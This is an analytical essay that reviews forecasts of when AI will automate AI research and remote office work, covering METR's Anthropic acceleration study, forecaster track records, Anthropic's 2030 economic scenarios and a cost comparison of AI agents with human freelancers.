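The move in December 2025 came mostly from a new forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. This was in large part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

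By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had added results from three new AI models and switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon tests, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which was a judgement rather than a measurement. In the simplified example above, going from three years at 5.5 months per doubling to one year at 4 months brings the date forward by about 21 months. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half.

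In August the group looked for a better measure than the time horizon, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assumed that the gain above 1x (no speed-up) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2x, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

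Nobody knows the current uplift either. A METR study published in February found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, employees reported a typical uplift of 4x. The same calculation gives September 2027 for an uplift of 4x, May 2029 for 1.2x, and spring 2030 for 1.04x.

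The survey is weak evidence for the highest figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that such a survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't clearly correspond to any particular definition of uplift. Kokotajlo argued that even if employees exaggerate, the growth in their answers is informative as long as they don't exaggerate more each time. This is plausible, but employees who watch their company's AI improve every month might well exaggerate more with each survey.

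Three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates in August, which somewhat reassured the authors. Their medians moved earlier by only about half a year.

### How the original scenario compares with events

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to 75%, and by August it was 70–90%.

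The 65% figure averages many measures, which can hide slow progress on the most important one, coding uplift. A critique in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that coding uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario called for, by the authors' own estimate, and that the 65% figure relied largely on benchmark scores and data center construction. Revenue at the leading AI companies, which is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, was at 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded it.

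Simpler extrapolations also turned out too slow. In a March 2025 essay, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and gave figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. Many readers accused Todd of believing company hype. Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had passed those figures early. Past underestimates are a reason not to dismiss a short timeline just because it sounds extreme, though they don't prove that today's forecasts are also too slow.

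### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision relies mainly on an investigation by METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

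METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the pace had probably doubled, but would not be surprised if it had increased by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

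Models that the public can't use account for part of this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone looking only at released models could explain the data as one jump, at the model called Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

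Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure misleading.

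How much of the acceleration comes from AI is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

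Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

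The AP (2026) report's summary described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out that METR's measure covers well-specified tasks. A model can improve twice as fast on tasks with clear answers without improving twice as fast at handling a manager's vague request.

Even so, the result surprised people who follow AI progress closely. Ryan Greenblatt, whose doubling times appear above, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but did not write the report, concluded from the result that Anthropic had apparently already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models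 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This estimate follows roughly from METR's numbers, since 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. The estimated speed-up was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive of the three.

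To speed up overall progress by 1.7 times, AI has to make researchers considerably more than 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. In November, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Because the SAR is a harder milestone than the AC, their views changed by more than the dates suggest. The authors assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although they want companies and governments to slow it. If governments did intervene, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

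They used several methods to get there:

- Projecting the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gives an SAR between July and September 2027.
- Projecting the uplift that AI company employees report gives mid-2028.
- Projecting Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does gives late 2027. By the company's own estimate, Claude led under 1% of this work in February 2026 and over 26% in August.
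- Keeping only the runs of the forecasting model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2x in May.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all four methods rely heavily on data from AI companies, mostly Anthropic. If Anthropic's scores or its employees' impressions are misleading, several of the dates are wrong at once. The last method also uses a forecasting model that gave what happened a chance of less than 4%, so the runs that match are its most extreme ones. The authors could not firmly conclude why the model had gone wrong. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

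The December 2025 revision had moved the dates later largely because it no longer predicted that AI would help much with AI research at an early stage. METR's report suggested that this was too pessimistic, and the dates moved earlier again. Any doubt about the 80% attribution or the 1.9x estimate should correspondingly reduce confidence in the November forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepted that the evidence points to earlier dates but still put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

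For office workers, the date of the SAR matters less than how soon TED-AI follows it. A 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 makes sense only if AI that can do all AI research would probably learn to do every other desk job within months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings provide no evidence about this step because they concern the automation of AI research, and most people who expect a long wait for general automation already thought AI research might come first. This objection seems right to me, given the evidence METR published.

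### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long argued that full automation is decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, he gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. The two disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI without more chips or more real-world data. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not.

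Erdil doubts that such a loop can run for long on a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. If an advance takes a company six months of thinking and coding and six months of running experiments, AI that makes the thinking and coding ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 6.6, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the pace. Kokotajlo's side can reply that better researchers choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which is why research taste matters so much in the group's forecasts. How far taste can replace computing power is an open question, and the answer could account for the difference between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2040.

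Data may be a bottleneck outside AI research too. A company can test a new training method in days, but it takes a year to find out whether a sales team's approach kept its customers for a year. Faster AI researchers can't shorten that wait, although they might find ways to learn more from existing records. Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run AI on large numbers of chips, and expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to change the models' nature dramatically.

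The 2026 results count partly against Erdil. If computing power were already a tight limit, AI should not have been able to speed up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the main cause, and Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If so, some of the speed-up came from the resource Erdil considers scarce. A 1.7x speed-up is also far below the 20x of the loop Erdil has in mind, in which ten years of progress might take six months.

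### Patel's argument about learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that AI models are less useful at work than their test scores suggest because they don't learn on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first month, but remembers corrections, picks up the company's habits and is much better after six months. A model can read notes about earlier work, but however many assignments it is given, its underlying abilities stay the same until its developer trains it again.

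In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. But his timeline is now much shorter. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

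Patel reconciles the two views by arguing that AI research depends less on the abilities that models lack. In mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, since a company can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient and doesn't much care whether anyone understands why. Persistent agents that combine known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress. Once they have automated AI research, they could work on the learning problem. Kokotajlo likewise expects that, at that stage, limitations such as models' need for large amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly."

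The comparison with mathematics is the weak point. A proof is right or wrong, but a promising result in a small experiment may disappear in a large one. Testing every idea at full size would be far too expensive, so somebody has to judge which small results to believe. In Epoch AI's November tests, the best models were still weak at this. The tests included few such tasks, and none involved training a frontier model, so they don't refute Patel. But they suggest that this kind of judgement, which his argument depends on, has improved more slowly than problem-solving.

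Patel's older argument has held up better. It would help explain why models could match Epoch's outside contractor on one task but never matched Epoch's own staff, although simple mistakes also contributed to that gap. In early 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that developers would mostly solve continual learning by 2029 or 2030, while some Anthropic employees expected a satisfactory solution within the year.

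The two sides also expect office automation to proceed differently. If Patel and Kokotajlo are right, employers may see only modest replacement until AI research is automated, and then a sudden jump across most occupations. Slow change in offices would then be weak evidence that widespread automation is far off. If Erdil and Lambert are right, automation will spread field by field as developers collect the necessary data, starting with fields that have quick, checkable results.

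Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 differ enough to make the year a useful test. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is more likely than not. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. In July 2026, models still couldn't reliably play-test a real-time game, so even Erdil's slower forecast requires a great deal of progress in a year.

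## Forecasts from company leaders, surveys and forecasting panels

Company leaders, AI researchers and forecasting panels have predicted when AI will take over office work, with dates ranging from 2027 to the next century. They disagree partly because some predicted what AI would be able to do, while others predicted how employers would use it. Since early 2025, AI's abilities have improved faster than most forecasters predicted, but slightly slower than company leaders predicted. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on jobs by 2026.

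### What company leaders predicted

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Early 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | 2027 |

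Only Amodei's prediction is about people losing their jobs. Suleyman's is about tasks, and it could mean either that AI will be able to do them or that companies will have handed them over. If companies handed over 60% of the tasks in an office and the amount of work stayed the same, four people could do what ten did before. That would be a more drastic change than the one Amodei warned about, since it would affect senior staff too. The deadline makes more sense if Suleyman meant ability, because few companies could reorganize so thoroughly by 2027.

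SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches tool to monitor jobs lost to AI systems* (2026) mentions a later essay in which Amodei repeated the warning, but it gives his original prediction as "all" entry-level white-collar jobs instead of half. Readers can check the prediction in May 2030 if the five years still run from May 2025, but if each restatement restarts them, it is hard to see how the prediction could fail.

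Leaders' shorter-term predictions have scored poorly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker, marks as missed both Altman's prediction and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true. But the tracker picks the "loudest" predictions, and it scores one that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If Suleyman's timing is off by the same factor, AI will automate most white-collar tasks between early 2027 and late 2030.

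Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, saw a sharp tension between this and Amodei's warnings. The two claims are compatible, because McCrory was describing the past and Amodei was warning about the period up to 2030.

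### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 McCrory and four colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy, with an interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*, on Anthropic's website. The technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), stresses that the scenarios are not predictions and attaches no probabilities to them. The figures below come from both publications and from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

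| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all US tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | Up 0.1 points | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Employment in cognitive occupations | Little change | Down about 4% | Down more than 20% |
| Workers' share of national income (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

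"Cognitive occupations" are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. Remote knowledge workers are a much smaller group, holding between a tenth and a third of jobs. A 20% fall in cognitive employment would equal about 12% of all US employment. If the whole loss fell on remote jobs, it would eliminate more than a third of them, even if they make up a third of all jobs.

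In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, most of it without help. But companies use it for only 12% of tasks across the economy, or roughly a fifth of cognitive work, and cognitive employment falls by just 4%. Employment falls by less than AI use would suggest because some of that use helps workers instead of replacing them, cheaper services raise demand, and new tasks appear. The 4% is not an independent finding, since it depends largely on the authors' assumptions, including how widely companies adopt AI and how many new tasks it creates.

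Another assumption concerns what buyers do when AI makes a task cheaper. In the model, the share of all spending that goes to a task is

s = ω (c/P)^(1−σ)

where ω is the task's original share, c is its cost, P is the general price level, and σ measures how readily buyers switch toward whatever has become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. If AI cuts the relative cost of reviewing contracts to a quarter, buyers then spend only half as large a share of their money on it (0.25^0.5), and more on things AI can't do. This helps explain why pay outside cognitive occupations ends up 34% higher in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI, while cognitive pay ends up 11.5% lower. Published estimates of σ range from below one to above one, and a value of 1.5 would reverse the result, doubling the share of spending that goes to automated contract review.

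The model uses the same σ between a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a lawyer, so cheap AI work draws few customers away from human work in the model. This assumption may be reasonable where clients care who did the work, but it would be badly wrong for a drop-in remote worker, whose output clients could not tell from a person's.

Amodei's unemployment range of 10–20% matches only the extreme scenario, which Anthropic thinks would probably require AI that improves itself. A rough calculation reaches the bottom of that range. If a fifth of cognitive jobs are entry-level, losing half of those entry-level jobs would put 6% of all workers out of a job. Adding ordinary unemployment of about 4% brings the total to about 10%, if none of the displaced workers finds other work.

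Most economists' published estimates are milder. Korinek and colleagues place the modest scenario slightly above a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, match the substantial one to 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies, and group the extreme one with accounts such as AI 2027. In a survey about AI's future, the answers of 10,980 American adults implied something close to the substantial scenario, though about 10% held views in line with the extreme one.

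Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which way the scenarios err. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, faster research raises productivity by well under 1% by 2030 because physical tasks limit the gain, so the model can't produce the feedback loop the AI Futures Project expects. It also leaves out recessions, in which laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs.

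Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. A calm job market in 2026 is therefore compatible with all three.

### Why AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the top AI conferences, as its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* explains. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

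| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of AI doing every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

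The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey seems illogical, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The occupation question covers occupations for which someone *could* build the machines, whether or not anyone uses them, and the task question is even more explicit: "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless attributes the later date for occupations to the need for economic deployment as well as capability.

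The more likely explanation is that the two questions make people think of different things. They may picture "every task" as a list of separate problems for AI to solve, and "every occupation" as surgeons, priests and chief executives, including the parts of their jobs that nobody writes down. The researchers may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions. In either case, the answers are not reliable dates for two separate events. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers to both questions and got a median of 2073.

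These medians depend on statistical choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. Adamczewski used a different method and got 2110 for full automation instead of 2116, a tiny difference compared with the effect of changing the question.

Both questions also cover physical work such as plumbing, which needs good robots. The researchers would presumably give earlier dates for work done entirely on a computer. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier.

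AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026, with "sooner than we thought" in the title. At least one of its forecasts has already proved far too late. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found. Mathematics was the field with the biggest surprise, so the survey's other dates may be off by less than 28 years. But the respondents had not seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026, so their forecasts for office work are also out of date.

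### What the forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel called LEAP, which collects verifiable predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and members of the public.

The median LEAP expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the forecast. Even if all those hours were in cognitive occupations, AI would assist with less than 30% of the work there, and assisting workers is less than replacing them. If Suleyman's prediction for 2027 is right, the median expert was wrong by a wide margin.

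The panel's closest counterpart to Amodei's warning is its forecast of the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have at most a year's experience. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected this share to stay near its current low, and some experts named AI as a reason. This forecast is not necessarily milder than Amodei's warning, because the share would stay the same even if the companies halved both junior and senior hiring.

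Experts and superforecasters differ more over how fast AI itself will improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate of the chance of this was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is less than this threefold acceleration but would have surprised most of the superforecasters.

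In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, the median participant expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. This is much earlier than AI Impacts' 2047, but the dates are not directly comparable because the 2030 forecast excludes physical work. People who choose to fill in a survey about AI progress also probably take rapid progress more seriously than most. Still, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the participants' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

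### Who has been right so far

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and by just a little.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
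| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists with at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
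| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most panelists', so the typical forecast was too low by even more. But Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A small gain from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds of success double every six months, a score that starts at 2% is still below 8% after a year, but it reaches 25% after two years and 57% after three. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have followed a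 similar pattern, so a low score on a new test of office work is a poor reason to expect slow progress.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment by now. Much of the reason is that AI is used for a small share of work. If AI assisted with 5.7% of work and halved the time needed for it, companies saved less than 3% of working time, spread across many jobs. Spending on AI is also small compared with wages. US workers earn roughly $18 trillion a year (60% of an economy of about $30 trillion). If every dollar of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $100 billion in revenue came from the US and replaced five dollars of wages, the wages replaced would still be less than 3% of the total, and much of that revenue comes from customers who aren't replacing anyone.

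### What a good record says about replacement

A forecaster who correctly predicted benchmark scores deserves more trust about whether agents will be able to do remote work, but that is only the first premise of the claim that agents will replace remote workers. The same forecaster may have no special knowledge of how long a bank takes to approve new software or whether its customers will accept an agent.

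In the AI Digest survey, for example, respondents were about right on benchmarks but overestimated how much the public would care about AI by the end of 2025. Public attention is very different from employment, but both depend on how people react to the technology, which benchmark trends can't predict.

A correct forecast about employment so far is also limited evidence that the forecaster is right about later years. Someone who expects mass replacement in 2029 and someone who expects it never to happen could both have predicted few job losses in 2026. That outcome counts against people who predicted large losses by now, but it doesn't show which of the other two is right. Testing their views before 2029 requires questions about the intervening years on which they disagree, such as how many people a company will employ in a department where agents already pass most tests.

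Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in an AI lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. Patel and Kokotajlo expect a sudden jump in abilities once AI automates AI research. All three could be right if abilities jump but companies take years to adapt because the new agents are not drop-in replacements for workers.

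### What the forecasters stand to gain

A warning about job losses can help an AI company raise money by convincing investors that its products will soon replace expensive workers. But it can also bring regulation and public hostility, which gives the company a reason to be reassuring. Anthropic has published both warnings and reassurances. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says the company is "not seeking job displacement" and is trying to prevent or minimize it. Commercial interest is a reason to check these statements carefully, but it doesn't show whether they overstate or understate job losses.

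People inside AI companies expect faster change than outsiders. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of the company's employees think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. In the 25 interviews behind *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were also more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

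Self-interest could explain this, but so could selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company. The staff may also know more, because they use models before the public does, and 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use. Their jobs are different too. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. A programmer at Anthropic may be right about programming but misjudge how soon AI will do an insurance adjuster's job.

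Superforecasters have less to gain from AI than company leaders do, but they made larger errors in Todd's comparison, so having less at stake doesn't make a forecaster accurate. Todd isn't neutral either, having argued publicly for short timelines and then graded those forecasts, though the grading includes several embarrassing misses.

In both groups that Sacher and colleagues studied, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff and other Americans therefore seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to jobs. Both groups could be wrong about the effect on jobs, and nobody yet has a track record of predicting it.

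## What an AI agent costs compared with a person

An agent can do some programming tasks for a tenth of an engineer's wage or less. But an employer also pays for the agent's failures and for someone to find them. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, these extra costs may have made the best agent of July 2026 more expensive than hiring a person. By November the best agent probably saved a little money. The second premise, that agents cost less than people once the employer has paid for supervision and mistakes, already holds for some remote work. How much more work it holds for depends more on success rates than on the price of AI.

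### What the employer pays for

AI companies charge developers by the token. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Agents read far more than they write, because at every step the model rereads the record of everything it has done so far. If a project takes 200 steps and the record averages 100,000 tokens, the model reads 20 million tokens, which would cost $160 at full price. But Anthropic stores material the model has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it (a "cache read"), so the rereading costs about $4. Writing 1,000 tokens at each step adds $8.

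Cache reads can still make up most of the bill. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) priced 8,002 steps of a coding agent's work with Claude Fable 5 and found that cache reads made up 67% of the cost. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75% without changing its base price (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In November it cut its main prices by 20% (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the price of cache reads fell by the same proportion. For work like that in *Two Meters*, the two cuts together reduce the bill by about 60% if the newer models use no more tokens. They may well use more. Some subscribers, who pay a monthly fee rather than per token, complained that Fable 5.1 used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes.

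An agent also needs a computer and software. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents mostly free programs, such as Blender for 3D modeling, but a firm whose clients expect files from commercial software would have to buy licenses. Renting a graphics processor for the full 24 hours allowed for each project would add $48, assuming a rate of $2 an hour.

The employer also has to pay people to brief the agent and check its work. A freelancer needs a brief too, so only the extra briefing counts as a cost of using AI. Checking costs more. In the original Remote Labor Index tests, Mazeika and colleagues had two or three evaluators look at each project, which took 23 to 34 minutes in total. An employer would probably need longer.

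### When to try an agent first

Suppose an employer gives a project to an agent, has someone check the result, and hires a person only if the agent has failed. Call the cost of the attempt k, the cost of checking v, the agent's chance of success p, and the price of a person H. The employer always pays k + v, and pays H as well whenever the agent fails, so the average cost is

k + v + (1 − p) × H

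Hiring a person straight away costs H. Trying the agent first is therefore cheaper when

k + v < p × H

Short programming tasks meet this condition easily. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, put the cost of an hour-long debugging task at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If the attempt costs $5, the check $10 and the engineer $75, the agent needs to succeed only 20% of the time. Checking is cheap here because programmers can run automatic tests, but architects have no such test for whether a bathroom design is good.

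### The rule applied to freelance projects

The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. Mazeika and colleagues give an average of $633, which doesn't match their total, but the difference is too small to affect the results below. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in July, so p × H was about $95. The Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the whole budget every time, a client who tried it before hiring a person would have lost an average of about $55 per project, even if checking the work cost nothing.

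Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% raises p × H to $248. Anthropic's launch page doesn't give the cost of the attempts, so the table below assumes $120, the July budget less November's 20% price cut, and an hour of checking at $50. The third row replaces the $120 with $60, which is what $150 of work would cost after both price cuts if Fable 5.2 used tokens the way paddo's agent did.

| Case | Chance of success (p) | Attempt (k) | Checking (v) | p × H | Saved per project |
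|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, full budget | 15.8% | $150 | $50 | $95 | −$105 |
| Fable 5.2, reduced budget | 41.3% | $120 | $50 | $248 | $78 |
| Fable 5.2, cheaper cache reads | 41.3% | $60 | $50 | $248 | $138 |
| Hypothetical: free AI | 41.3% | $0 | $50 | $248 | $198 |
| Hypothetical: better AI | 80% | $120 | $50 | $480 | $310 |

A saving of $78 is 13% of the cost of hiring a person. Even free AI would save only a third of that cost, because a person would still have to redo the 59% of projects that the agent failed. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time at today's assumed cost would save about half.

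### How the estimate could be wrong

The biggest unknown is how much the agents spent. The Center for AI Safety set its budget caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. In 2025 the cap was $30 and agents spent an average of $2.34. The July agents probably used much more of their budget, since they kept revising until a critic agent approved the work. Fable 5 could still have saved money if, for example, it spent $40 per project and checking cost less than $55.

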